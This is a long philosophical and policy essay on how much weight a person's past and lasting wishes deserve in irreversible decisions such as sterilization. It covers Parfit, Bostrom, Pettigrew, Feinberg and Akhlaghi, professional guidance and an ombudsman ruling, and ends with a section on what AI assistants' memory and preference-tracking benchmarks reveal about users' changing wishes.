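Another of Parfit's examples is harder to dismiss. He imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a fund for it. Then, with only a few years to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If all the desires of his life counted equally, and counted for more the longer he had them, his fifty-year desire to save Venice might outweigh everything he will want from now on. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit uses this result against the theory that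 a rational person gives equal weight to all her desires, whenever she has them. If defenders of the theory reply that past desires don't count, they need a new explanation of why future desires count as much as present ones.

Surgeons who warn about regret face a similar question. They may ask a woman of 27 to consider that she might want a baby at 37, but they would hardly ask a woman of 37 to give weight to having wanted one ten years earlier. A surgeon could answer that the older woman has to live with the outcome, while her younger self can no longer be disappointed by it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, defends a principle that supports this answer. He imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that her feelings about a life count if she has them while leading it, and that how she would have felt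 about it if she had never led it is irrelevant. If Ruth stays childless, a longing for a baby at 37 would therefore count against that life, but the horror a devoted mother feels at the thought of never having had her children would not.

### Adding up the years

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom gives weight to past wishes by arguing that a desire's ethical weight is proportional to how long the person has it, other things being equal. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that it is good to satisfy people's desires even if they never find out. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and someone will paint a wall after they die. Alice wants it yellow for both hours, while Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. Yellow would satisfy everything Alice wanted, but blue or green would satisfy only half of what Bob wanted over his life. Since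 Alice and Bob matter equally, Bostrom concludes that the wall should be yellow. If each minute of wanting counts for one unit, yellow scores 120, and blue and green score 60 each.

Bostrom also argues against counting only a person's latest desire. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of a distant person's desires have already occurred, so someone could escape an obligation by travelling fast enough. But all observers agree on the order in which one person had her desires, and a surgeon in the same room as the patient can easily tell which came last.

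Even if Bostrom is right, a helper who followed his rule would seldom favor an old wish over a new one. Suppose a woman wanted children for ten years and now wants none. An equally strong new wish will outweigh the old one if it lasts more than ten years, so her helper still has to predict how long it will last. The rule gives a very different answer only when someone has little time left, as in the Venice example, which is also where the rule is hardest to accept.

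### What earlier selves gave up

Past wishes might have a stronger claim if the person now benefits from what her earlier selves gave up. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea from a case about two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go to university, but she leans slightly against it. If she goes because of her grandmother's wish, few people would say she decided badly.

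Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and stayed in to practice and study when her friends went out. Two weeks ago her values flipped, and now she wants to study particle physics. On the same day, a university offers her a place and some friends ask her to join their band. Her earlier selves' hard work helped her win the place, so Pettigrew argues that she may give their values some weight, and that in some versions of the case she must.

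Giving Blandine's past wishes some weight may not change her decision. Suppose she now rates physics at 8 and the band at 5, while her earlier selves rated them at 2 and 9. On the weighted average that Pettigrew also uses for future selves, the band scores higher only if her earlier selves get more than 30% of the weight.

One objection is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that a person is like a group made up of her selves at different times. Blandine's earlier selves never changed their minds either, because they ceased to exist while still holding their values. But Blandine may remember both wanting to be a musician and why she stopped wanting it. If she decided she had been wrong about what matters, it seems odd to honor that mistake on behalf of the earlier selves who made it. Pettigrew can resist this objection only because he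 doesn't think values are right or wrong in that way.

His rule about obligations also applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. He distinguishes a sacrifice from an investment, which a person makes in the hope of getting something back. If Blandine practiced so that she would one day be a musician, she was investing, and she owes her earlier selves nothing. She has an obligation only if they worked to give her a free choice later. Similarly, if Ruth left a boyfriend at 24 because he wanted children, she was investing in the childless life she wanted, so leaving him doesn't oblige her to have the operation.

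People can also owe their past selves something without having to do what those selves wanted. In *What We Owe Past Selves*, Munch argues that we should sometimes respect the privacy of our past selves, as many people think we should respect the privacy of the dead. Ruth might have a reason not to show her surgeon the diary she kept at 15, even though it would support her case. But that wouldn't mean she also had a reason to become a marine biologist just because the diary says she will.

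Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* offers a different account of why the past might matter. If someone has paid $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket for a band he likes better, he should use the free ticket, because the $120 is gone either way. But some later choices affect what earlier efforts were worth. Kauppinen imagines a biologist who has spent nine years on a successful campaign against a corporation's harmful cattle feed. The corporation offers her a splendid laboratory, but if she accepts, the corporation will quickly undo what she achieved. Kauppinen argues that she has a self-interested reason to refuse, even if a pill could make her forget the campaign.

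This would explain why the past wish to save Venice seems to have a stronger claim than the past wish to be a poet. If Parfit stops paying, fifty years of work may come to nothing, whereas writing poems at 40 would do little for the boy who wanted to be a poet. Ruth's past wish not to have children is more like the wish to be a poet. She has already had the childless years she wanted, and surgery at 27 can't make them better. If she and her cousin will both want no children for the rest of their lives, Kauppinen's account doesn't give Ruth a better claim to an operation.

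### Whether a lasting wish is one's own

A helper might also value stability as a sign that a wish is really Ruth's own. The best-known test comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and does not want to act on it, while the other is glad to have it. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the one she acts on. The unwilling addict may have craved the drug for twenty years without the craving becoming his own, and someone can fully endorse a wish she formed this morning. Ruth's helper can apply the test by asking whether she is glad to want no children or wishes she felt differently.

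The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives more weight to a person's past wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life good. His main example is Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. He imagines that before her illness she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thinks her doctors should follow it, because it expresses her view of her life as a whole and she can no longer form a new one. Critics such as the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser object that Margo would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of a plan that no longer means anything to her.

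Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument doesn't give Ruth's past wishes authority over her present ones. Ruth is competent, so she can revise her view of her life. Her twelve years make it more likely that she cares about being childless in this deeper way, but a helper can find that out by asking what she wants her life to be about.

The philosopher John Christman argues that whether a wish is someone's own depends partly on how she came to have it. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the wish if she had paid attention to it and nothing had stopped her from thinking clearly. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks whether she would feel alienated from the wish if she reflected on its history in a variety of conditions. This second test is close to robustness. Ruth's twelve years help her pass it only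 if they gave her chances to reflect in different conditions, such as when she was happy, when she was lonely, and when she was among people who disagreed with her.

### A wish that comes from indoctrination

Leah, a hypothetical 28-year-old, grew up in a sect that taught her that the world would soon end and that bringing a child into it was a sin. She has wanted to be sterilized since she was 12. Her sixteen years of wanting this are good evidence of what she will want if she stays in the sect, but poor evidence of what she would want if she left, because she has never heard anyone she trusts question the belief behind her wish.

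Leah passes Frankfurt's test because she is proud of her wish, which is probably also a critical interest in Dworkin's sense. Of the three tests, only Christman's takes the sect into account. If the leaders punish doubt, Leah's lack of any past resistance to their teaching shows very little. A helper should talk to her alone, find out whether anyone has threatened her, and ask whether she would still want the operation if she stopped believing that the world was about to end.

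If Leah thinks this over carefully, feels no resentment about her upbringing, and still wants the operation, the helper has no good reason to say the wish isn't hers. Many families raise their daughters to want a lot of children, and few people would say those wishes aren't the daughters' own.

### A sincere conversion

Pettigrew describes Brenda, an atheist who loves art and visits the Vatican. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she goes back every day to see it, and she comes to believe in God. On the way home she has a car accident, and as she lies dying she asks for a priest. Pettigrew contrasts her with Bill, another lifelong atheist, who has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest too.

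Some philosophers think cases like Bill's show that past values count, because if they didn't, he should obviously call the priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his old values and that terror is tempting him to act against them. If so, his present values count against calling the priest, without any appeal to his past ones. Brenda's values have really changed, so she can call a priest.

On Parfit's view, Brenda can ignore her years of atheism because she now rejects the beliefs behind them. She also passes Frankfurt's test, and on Dworkin's view a competent person is free to revise her critical interests. Her past is useful only for predicting whether her new faith will last, which hardly matters if she has an hour to live. If she had survived and wanted to give her house to the church, a friend could reasonably have pointed out that some conversions fade. A nurse who has just met Bill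 can't tell whether he has changed or is only frightened. She should call the priest for him too, because a visit he didn't really want would do him little harm, and she couldn't make up for refusing him a visit he did want.

### Ten years of wanting sterilization and two weeks of doubt

For ten years Dana has wanted to be sterilized, and her operation is booked for Thursday. She has had doubts for the past two weeks. Her helper might be tempted to say that she is only nervous and that ten years of wanting the operation outweigh two weeks of doubt.

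This may well be right as a forecast. Suppose that 100 women with records like Dana's book the operation, and that 4 of them have really changed their minds. All 4 have doubts in the last two weeks, and so do 10 of the other 96, because surgery is frightening. Of the 14 women with doubts, 10 still want the operation despite their doubts. But Dana's doubts have raised the chance that she has changed her mind from 4% to 29%, which is enough to justify a short delay if she wants one.

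Her record of wanting the surgery doesn't count as consent either. On Frankfurt's view, the wish is fully hers only if she endorses it now, and the surgeon needs her agreement on Thursday, however firmly she would have given it last year. The helper should ask what started the doubts and offer to find out whether the hospital can move her operation back a few weeks without sending her to the end of the line. If she says she is scared but still wants to go ahead, the helper should believe her, because people can be frightened of an operation they are sure they want.

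### Ten years of wanting children and two weeks of certainty

Carmen wanted children for ten years. Two weeks ago she became certain that she never wants any, and she asks for help getting sterilized. Bostrom's rule would count her ten years of wanting children against the operation, but also all the future years in which she wants none in its favor. On Parfit's view, she can ignore the old wish if she now thinks it was mistaken, and probably also if it has simply gone. On Pettigrew's view, she may want to do right by her past self, who took a dull job near her parents so that they could help with a baby. But that past self was investing in a family, so Carmen isn't obliged to have one. Even if she were, Pettigrew accepts that there may be some obligations of this kind that nobody is entitled to enforce, and her surgeon would not be entitled to enforce this one.

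Carmen's past matters much more as evidence. Something made her give up a wish that had lasted ten years, and her helper should ask what it was. If her partner left her two weeks ago, her certainty may fade along with her grief. If she learned that she carries a gene for a fatal disease, her certainty may be as firm as Ruth's. But she should know that IVF clinics can test embryos for many such genes.

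Waiting would also help Carmen more than Ruth. Suppose Carmen has a 40% chance of regretting the operation, and half of the women who would regret it change their minds within three months. A three-month wait would then have a 20% chance of saving her from regret. Ruth has a 12% chance of regret and, if she would regret the operation, a one-in-six chance of discovering this during a one-year wait, so that wait would have a 2% chance of saving her from regret. Carmen's helper can tell her this and suggest that she use an IUD in the meantime. This advice would be just as good if Carmen had never wanted children before deciding against them during a crisis.

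## When a helper may hold back from a competent adult

Carmen's helper has good reason to suggest a delay, because her sudden certainty might come from shock. The rival to the stability argument holds that a competent, informed and voluntary choice made now is enough, but it also allows for a delay here, because a woman in shock may not be choosing voluntarily. But hardly anyone is fully informed and clear-headed when making a big decision, so a helper needs to know how voluntary a choice has to be.

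### How voluntary is voluntary enough

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. A perfectly voluntary choice is made by a competent person who has the relevant facts right, hasn't been threatened or manipulated, and isn't exhausted, drunk, in pain or in a hurry. Few real choices are like that, so Feinberg asks whether a choice is voluntary enough for the purpose. The riskier the choice and the harder its possible harm is to undo, the more voluntary it has to be. Owen can choose a tattoo voluntarily enough when he is a little tired, but Ruth's surgeon shouldn't rely on a consent form she signs at the end of a night shift.

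Feinberg imagines a doctor who won't prescribe a drug because it will harm the patient. If the patient insists the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a fact, so his choice isn't voluntary enough. If he says he wants to harm himself, the doctor should presume that something has distorted his judgment, though the patient may be able to show otherwise. If he understands the harm and thinks the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would let him take the risk, provided nothing else makes his choice involuntary. Ruth is closest to this last case when she accepts that she might regret the operation and wants it anyway.

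The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock object that Feinberg's view is inconsistent. Feinberg holds that people's right to run their own lives takes priority over their welfare, yet on his scale, whether their choice counts depends partly on the possible harm to their welfare.

One reply is that the scale concerns how sure a helper should be. Let v be the probability that Ruth's choice is voluntary, H the harm of sterilizing someone who hasn't really chosen it, and D the harm of delaying someone who has. Going ahead does less expected harm than delaying if:

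(1 − v) × H < v × D

This is the same as v > H / (H + D). If H is nine times D, the surgeon should be at least 90% sure that Ruth is choosing voluntarily. If a pregnancy during the delay would be so dangerous that D triples, 75% is enough. For a tattoo, where the two harms may be about equal, the threshold is 50%. If the surgeon could be certain that Ruth's choice was voluntary, v would be 1 and no amount of harm to her would justify holding back, which keeps the priority that Feinberg wanted.

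### Whose values set the standard

Buchanan and Brock's book *Deciding for Others* (1989) proposes a sliding scale for competence. The worse a patient's choice looks to other people, compared with the alternatives, the better the patient must be able to understand and reason. A patient who accepts a spinal tap for suspected meningitis needs only minimal competence, because the test is clearly in his interest. A woman choosing between two reasonable treatments for breast cancer needs more, and a patient who refuses surgery for simple appendicitis needs the most. The same patient might therefore be competent to accept the surgery but not to refuse it. Critics find this odd, since he has to understand the same facts either way.

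A more serious objection is that the scale lets helpers decide by their own values. Suppose two surgeons agree on every medical fact about Ruth. One thinks a childless life is about as good as any other, and so requires an ordinary level of understanding from Ruth. The other thinks Ruth would be giving up the best thing in life, so she requires the highest level and finds that Ruth's explanation falls just short. The second surgeon may sincerely believe that she is only assessing Ruth's competence, and Ruth will find that verdict harder to challenge than an open disagreement about motherhood.

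The formula has the same weakness. If a surgeon thinks H is 49 times D, she has to be 98% sure, and few conversations could make her that sure about another person's mind. Under the law in England and Wales, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity, but a surgeon can get around this rule by demanding more from patients whose decisions she considers unwise.

One remedy is to let the patient judge the stakes. The surgeon can explain that the operation is permanent and say how often women regret it, while Ruth decides how bad regret would be compared with years of contraception she dislikes. This only partly solves the problem, because a husband's pressure may lead a woman to play down the harm as well as to ask for surgery.

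It also helps for a helper to check more carefully when the stakes are higher, rather than require the person to be cleverer. Ruth has to understand that nobody can put her tubes back, and Owen has to understand that removing a tattoo with a laser may leave a scar. Both ideas are simple, but the surgeon should spend half an hour making sure that Ruth has understood and that nobody is pressuring her, while a tattooist may need only a minute with Owen.

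### Where a long record fits

Ruth's twelve years can help show that her choice is voluntary. Suppose that 80% of the women who ask a surgeon for sterilization are choosing voluntarily, and that the surgeon wants to be 90% sure that Ruth is. If a long record is three times as common among these women as among the others, Ruth's record raises the chance from 80% to 92%. A private conversation that found no pressure or misunderstanding would raise it by the same amount without the record, if it were equally strong evidence.

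The version of Ruth who decided last Tuesday can therefore meet the same standard without a long record of wanting the operation. If a private conversation leaves the surgeon sure enough, a soft paternalist has no grounds for also requiring her to wait until she has wanted it for a year.

In its 2024 statement on permanent contraception, ACOG similarly discourages doctors from routinely requiring steps to verify "sustained intent", such as a mental health consultation, because these create another barrier. But it gives earlier wishes a special role when the patient is in prison. Between 2006 and 2010, more than 140 women in California prisons had their tubes tied at public expense. They had signed consent forms, many of which were defective, and reported significant pressure from prison and hospital doctors.

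ACOG therefore recommends that an imprisoned woman ideally have a documented request from before she went to prison, because a request she made while free can't have come from pressure in prison. A private conversation with a doctor can't rule out pressure if the doctor may be the one applying it. A request from the month before her arrest would serve this purpose as well as an older one.

A woman may also ask for sterilization because she can't afford the IUD she would prefer. She could keep asking for years and still be doing so because she lacks the money. ACOG advises doctors to look for a low-cost reversible method if she would accept one. It also says they generally shouldn't sterilize a woman who first decides on the operation during labor, even if she is competent. On Feinberg's view, pain and urgency make her choice less voluntary, and the doctor can offer another contraceptive and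 discuss sterilization again later.

### Declining to operate and forbidding the operation

Someone can be involved in Ruth's decision in several ways, and holding back affects her differently in each.

| Involvement | What someone might do for Ruth | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Not interfering | Her father lets her go to her appointment | He hides her car keys and she misses it |
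| Informing | A pharmacist explains how surgery differs from an IUD | She has to look it up, or decides knowing less |
| Assisting | Her family doctor refers her to a surgeon | She has to find another way to a surgeon |
| Performing | The surgeon removes her tubes | She has to find another surgeon |

If Ruth is competent, her father needs an extremely good reason to hide her keys, because he would be stopping her from doing something she could otherwise do. The pharmacist has little reason to withhold information, since Ruth's choice is more voluntary if she understands it. The surgeon has more room to decline, because she would be cutting into Ruth's body and would be responsible for any mistake. She might also lack the training, or believe that removing healthy tubes is wrong. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, but they generally can't require a particular doctor to provide it.

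Feinberg was writing mainly about what the criminal law may forbid. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that he thought even taxes differ in kind from criminal penalties, partly because a conviction also condemns the offender. A surgeon who turns Ruth away neither punishes nor taxes her. A legal ban would stop every surgeon in the country, but if one surgeon refuses, Ruth can ask another. So even if the state has no right to forbid the operation, it doesn't follow that any particular surgeon has to perform it.

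But declining can still be paternalistic. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives the example of someone who won't help a friend put up shelves because he thinks the friend relies on others too much. He doesn't stop his friend from putting up the shelves, but he substitutes his own judgment for his friend's on a matter that is his friend's to decide. By this test, a surgeon is being paternalistic toward Ruth if she willingly sterilizes women of 40 but refuses Ruth to save her from regret, and is not if she declines because she objects to all sterilization.

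Individual refusals can also add up to something like a ban. If 70% of surgeons would refuse Ruth and each decides independently, the chance that five in a row refuse is about 17%. If they all follow the same unwritten rule against operating on childless women under 30, she could see fifty surgeons and be refused by all of them.

Institutions can have a similar effect. ACOG reports that one in six American patients received care in a Catholic-affiliated institution as of 2016. The rules for Catholic health care prohibit sterilization for contraception, although one study of seven states found that nearly half of the Catholic hospitals performed it. ACOG asks doctors who won't operate to tell the patient as early as possible, and to either provide another contraceptive she accepts or refer her elsewhere. A referral lets the surgeon decline to operate without making Ruth's decision for her.

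### The London manager and assumptions about motherhood

The gynecologist who saw Benn and Lupton's 26-year-old patient did what a soft paternalist would recommend. He suggested alternatives and explained that the operation carried a small risk of death and about a 1 in 300 risk of emergency surgery to repair damaged organs. She considered this and still wanted to be sterilized. Her concern that her partner might outlive her suggests she had thought carefully about the future.

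Benn and Lupton's arguments favor respecting such a choice. Besides their point about her future wishes, they noted that much modern surgery improves lives rather than saving them. A surgeon who performs cosmetic operations can't turn her away simply because she isn't ill. The risk of injury is a better reason for caution, because the surgeon would cause it. But surgeons accept such risks in other elective operations when the patient understands them.

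Many critics think doctors refuse women like her because of assumptions about women. One of the childfree women Campbell interviewed said her consultant laughed at her request and told her to come back when she was married and had children. Another consultant told a woman of 31 that she was only a kid and didn't know what she was missing. In *Voluntary Sterilisation of Childless Women under 30*, Masella and Marceau (2020) connect such refusals to societies that still expect women to have children. They recommend that doctors pay attention to the patient's own story and treat her as a partner in the decision.

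A husband's opinion can also affect how doctors respond. In a survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 70% of doctors said they would be somewhat or very likely to discourage a 26-year-old mother from being sterilized if her husband disagreed. Doctors have good reason to discuss the disagreement, since women whose relationships were in conflict before the operation were more likely to regret it. But his disagreement doesn't make her less competent, and a doctor who refuses only because he disagrees is letting him decide for her.

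A surgeon with old-fashioned views about women has reason to check her estimate of regret against the evidence and to ask whether she would refuse a man of the same age, though her views don't show that the estimate is wrong. Other doctors may dislike the pressure on women to have children and still expect their patients to give in to it. If they refused Ruth on that ground, they would be refusing her because of how other people are likely to treat her. They could instead warn her about the pressure and let her decide whether she can withstand it.

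### Professional guidance and the ombudsman's decision

ACOG now clearly sides with the patient. Its guidance says doctors should not set a minimum age or number of children. They should discuss the risk factors for later wanting a reversal, including youth, but ACOG considers it a form of paternalism to refuse a patient in order to protect her from regret. Like McQueen, ACOG holds that autonomy includes the freedom to make choices one may regret, which it calls the "dignity of risk". It also says doctors should treat the operation as medically indicated and time-sensitive, rather than elective.

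ACOG says that doctors who are unsure whether the operation is advisable should err on the side of the patient's autonomy. But when they doubt that her choice is voluntary, for example because she is in labor or her partner is pressuring her, ACOG wants them to slow down. This is consistent with Feinberg, who wants more caution when a decision is irreversible.

*Ethical and Legal Considerations for Sterilization Refusal in Nulliparous Women* (Izatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that many doctors hesitate to sterilize young women without children, although professional guidelines say that neither youth nor childlessness should be an obstacle. Canadian doctors have few guidelines of their own on such requests, but Izatt and colleagues reassure them that they are acting lawfully if they obtain and document informed consent.

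Leah Spasova, a psychologist from Oxfordshire, England, asked the National Health Service (NHS) to sterilize her, but the local board that decides which treatments to fund refused. The refusal led to an official decision in May 2026, and Tanno (2026) describes a ten-year battle in *British woman wins right to sterilization after exposing double standards*. The board didn't routinely pay for women's sterilization and gave the risk of regret as a reason, but it routinely paid for eligible men's vasectomies without treating regret as a reason to refuse.

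The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Women refused sterilisation because they might regret it* (2026) calls this approach unfair, inconsistent and based on subjective reasoning. Non-binding national clinical guidance says women should have access to sterilization and doctors should address the risk of regret through counseling rather than a blanket exclusion. The board had not explained why it departed from this guidance. It also rejected women's sterilization for lack of recent cost evidence but funded vasectomies without up-to-date cost figures.

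The ombudsman recommended that the board apologize and explain how it would review its policy, and the board agreed. The ombudsman did not order anyone to operate on Spasova. An advisory committee for six boards, four of which already funded the operation, has since recommended that all six fund it, and regret is no longer a ground for refusal.

Much of the decision rests on the different treatment of men and women, and a board could remove that difference by refusing to fund vasectomies too. The argument for counseling would still apply. A blanket exclusion treats a woman who has thought about regret for ten years like one who has never considered it, and a counselor can tell them apart. The exclusion also limits Spasova's options more than one surgeon's refusal would, since she can look for another surgeon but has no other public funder to ask. She complained that by rejecting her over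 regret, the board was "taking on liability for my feelings".

### A right to discover who one will become

A doctor might still object that Ruth can't make an informed choice, because she can't know how a permanent operation will change her. The philosopher Joona Räsänen similarly argues that abortion can transform a person, and suggests that consent to it may therefore be less stable than people assume. BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) argues in reply that the law already lets people consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery despite similar uncertainty. If Ruth knows that she can't predict all her future feelings, she is informed about that uncertainty too.

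Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, argues that this uncertainty is a reason to leave people alone. In the paper's example, Adam is thinking about becoming a parent, and his brother Charlie is thinking about trying to stop him. Much as Paul argued, neither brother can know in advance whether parenthood would be bad for Adam, so Charlie cannot use that to justify stopping him. Even if Charlie loved holding his own baby, Adam might feel fear and resentment. They would also face Ullmann-Margalit's problem of whether to go by Adam's present self or his future one.

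Akhlaghi concludes that Adam has a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for himself to find out who he will become. This right rests on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Other people may interfere only if something outweighs it, and the more deeply a choice is likely to change someone, the stronger their reason must be. Charlie would need a much better reason to stop Adam from going to university than to stop him from eating his first cheeseburger.

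Akhlaghi also accepts that people may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of his body just to find out what that is like. Ruth's case is different because she wants to be sterilized for the life it protects and doesn't consider the operation an injury, though a surgeon who thinks of sterilization as mutilation might compare her to this friend.

The right also fits Ruth awkwardly because the main transformative experience at issue is parenthood, which she wants to avoid. Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, defends a corresponding right to decline such experiences and to affirm the person one has already become. In Silver's example from *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that her future son will save humanity. Silver thinks that demanding she have the child would wrong her, even if she ought to have him.

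Silver bases this right on a person's history of making her own decisions, and accepts that someone who has only just become autonomous may not have it. Ruth's adult years without children could strengthen her claim. But the claim is against anyone who would make her become a mother. A surgeon who declines to operate doesn't make her become one if she can still use an IUD. The refusal comes closer to doing so if she has no reliable contraception and no access to abortion.

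Akhlaghi claims that even a reasoned argument can violate the right to revelatory autonomy. The University of Cambridge gives the example of telling an adult friend not to take a job, date someone or move abroad. Someone who offers a good argument respects the friend's ability to reason, but can still take the decision away from her by arguing too early or too forcefully, or by pretending to know what the experience would be like for her.

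This restricts how people give advice without forbidding it. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi works, some advice is permissible when a person asks for it, such as factual information. A surgeon can therefore tell Ruth how often young women who haven't given birth have regretted sterilization. Ruth has come for medical advice, and the surgeon isn't claiming to know whether she will regret it. Someone who tells her "You'll feel differently once you have a baby" does claim to know how she will feel, as Kerstin's gynecologist did when warning her.

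Ruth's sister is in between. She can say that she never wanted children either and now adores her son, as long as she doesn't insist that Ruth would feel the same. If she brings it up every Sunday, she is no longer giving Ruth anything new to think about. Saying nothing could also be a mistake, since Ruth might want to know that her sister changed her mind.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, doubt that explaining any of this requires a new right. They argue that Akhlaghi's account handles the unknown future no better than the views it replaces, and that the right covers some choices it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. The unknown future already makes the right's strength hard to judge, because that strength depends on how much a choice is likely to change someone, and Charlie may be as unsure about that as about whether Adam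 would enjoy being a father. But Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald agree with Akhlaghi that people have less justification than they usually think for interfering in such choices, even by argument.

Akhlaghi's right gives Owen little protection, because a forearm tattoo probably won't change what he cares about. If his sketch of a hawk looks like a pigeon, his friends can tell him so without being asked.

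## What an AI assistant can know about a user's past and future wishes

Ruth's surgeon can talk to her in private, watch how she reacts and, with her permission, call her family doctor. Her AI assistant usually has only what she types, anything it has saved from earlier conversations, and any documents she shares.

### A claim in one conversation

When Ruth types that she has not wanted children since she was 15, the assistant learns only that someone using her account says so today. She could be sincere and still leave out a year of doubt that now seems unimportant to her. Her boyfriend could be typing, or sitting beside her and telling her what to write. A surgeon can ask him to leave the room, but the assistant may not know he is there.

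A claim like Ruth's is also weaker evidence if people know that it gets them help. Suppose that 90% of people with a long record mention it, and 10% of people without one make one up. The claim is then nine times as common among people with a real record. If an assistant starts to help only people who report a long record, half of those without one might learn to claim they have one. The claim would then be less than twice as common among people with a real record.

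The claim reveals little about Ruth beyond what her request already does. The assistant can ask about doubts or former partners, and she can decide how much to tell it.

### Stored memory

By late 2026, ChatGPT and Claude could both carry information from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It doesn't keep every detail or search the whole history for every reply. Its newer system continually updates a summary of what seems relevant. Some users can still choose an older system that keeps a list of separate items.

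An up-to-date summary of a user's chats is useful for most purposes, but it is a poor way to tell whether a wish has lasted. If Ruth said in March that she might want a baby and in June that she didn't, the summary might keep only what she said in June. Her wish would then look steadier than it was. The old chats are better evidence because they contain what she said at the time.

Claude saves notes on separate topics as the user chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that by default Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Users can change this setting, but Claude then saves only what comes up afterward. A wish for sterilization would probably count as a health topic and a wish for a tattoo probably wouldn't, so Claude might have three weeks of notes about Owen's sketch and nothing about Ruth's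 operation. If Claude took a missing record to mean that a wish was new, it would be wrong most often about medical decisions. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, which may fill the gap if Ruth has kept them.

Both companies offer temporary chats that add nothing to memory, and people are most likely to use these for subjects they find embarrassing or painful. Ruth's doubts could therefore be missing from a record that contains all her confident statements. Shared accounts can also add false information. If her sister borrows her laptop to ask about IVF, the assistant may store a note that Ruth is trying for a baby. Even a perfect record would cover at most four of Ruth's twelve years, because ChatGPT became available only in late 2022.

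ChatGPT's memory has improved quickly. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that OpenAI's score for factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. With this many errors remaining, an assistant should still check a remembered preference before relying on it.

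Stored memory is a greater privacy risk than a single statement, because something Ruth said in one conversation can come up unexpectedly in another. Anyone who borrows her phone could ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. To remove a saved memory fully, she may have to delete the memory, the original chat, and any file or email that contains the same information. In Claude, a memory remains after she deletes the conversation it came from, unless she deletes it separately. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates the setting for sensitive topics with a gluten allergy, which Claude could consider when it suggests recipes. Ruth might gladly share an allergy but not her wish for sterilization. The same setting covers both, though she can delete individual entries.

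### Documents the user shares

A diary entry or a doctor's letter from the time avoids the errors of Ruth's memory, but she chooses which documents to share. Suppose she wrote about children in 100 diary entries and was against having them in 60. She could share ten genuine entries that all express the same view. Sharing the whole diary would solve this problem, but the documents most useful to the assistant are often the ones she has most reason to keep private. The diary would reveal far more about her, and about former boyfriends and relatives who never agreed to this.

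Documents are also easy to fake. An AI system can write a teenager's diary entry in seconds, and a typed page doesn't prove when it was written. An assistant often can't call the clinic that supposedly sent a letter, as a surgeon could. But Ruth has little reason to forge a diary to get help with a letter, since her surgeon will question her anyway.

### Whether models notice that a preference has changed

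Even a complete record is useful only if the assistant can tell which parts are out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. Some users mentioned an event that had changed a preference but didn't state the new one. One user, for example, liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, then preferred direct advice. The models had to choose which of five replies suited the user now.

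Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29% of the time on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models favored the outdated preference in this way. On a separate set of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%.

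The scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that hadn't, so most of the errors had some cause other than the pull toward old preferences.

The right answer may also be less clear in Ruth's case than in the test. At least two of three readers agreed with the intended new preference in 87% of a sample of 60 conversations about life events. But no event reliably shows how a woman's wish for children will change. If Ruth mentions that her mother has died, she might want a child more, less, or as much as before.

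When one added sentence had the user state the change, the two newer models scored 22 and 11 points higher. Memory tools that selected or summarized parts of the history did not solve the problem. Asking Ruth whether she still feels the same may therefore help an assistant more than a better memory would.

Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to make the simulated users realistic. Participants named a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this change may come from careless answers, and the study covered everyday preferences such as food and work style. Still, an assistant has reason to doubt even quite recent notes about what a user likes.

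### Predicting what a patient would want

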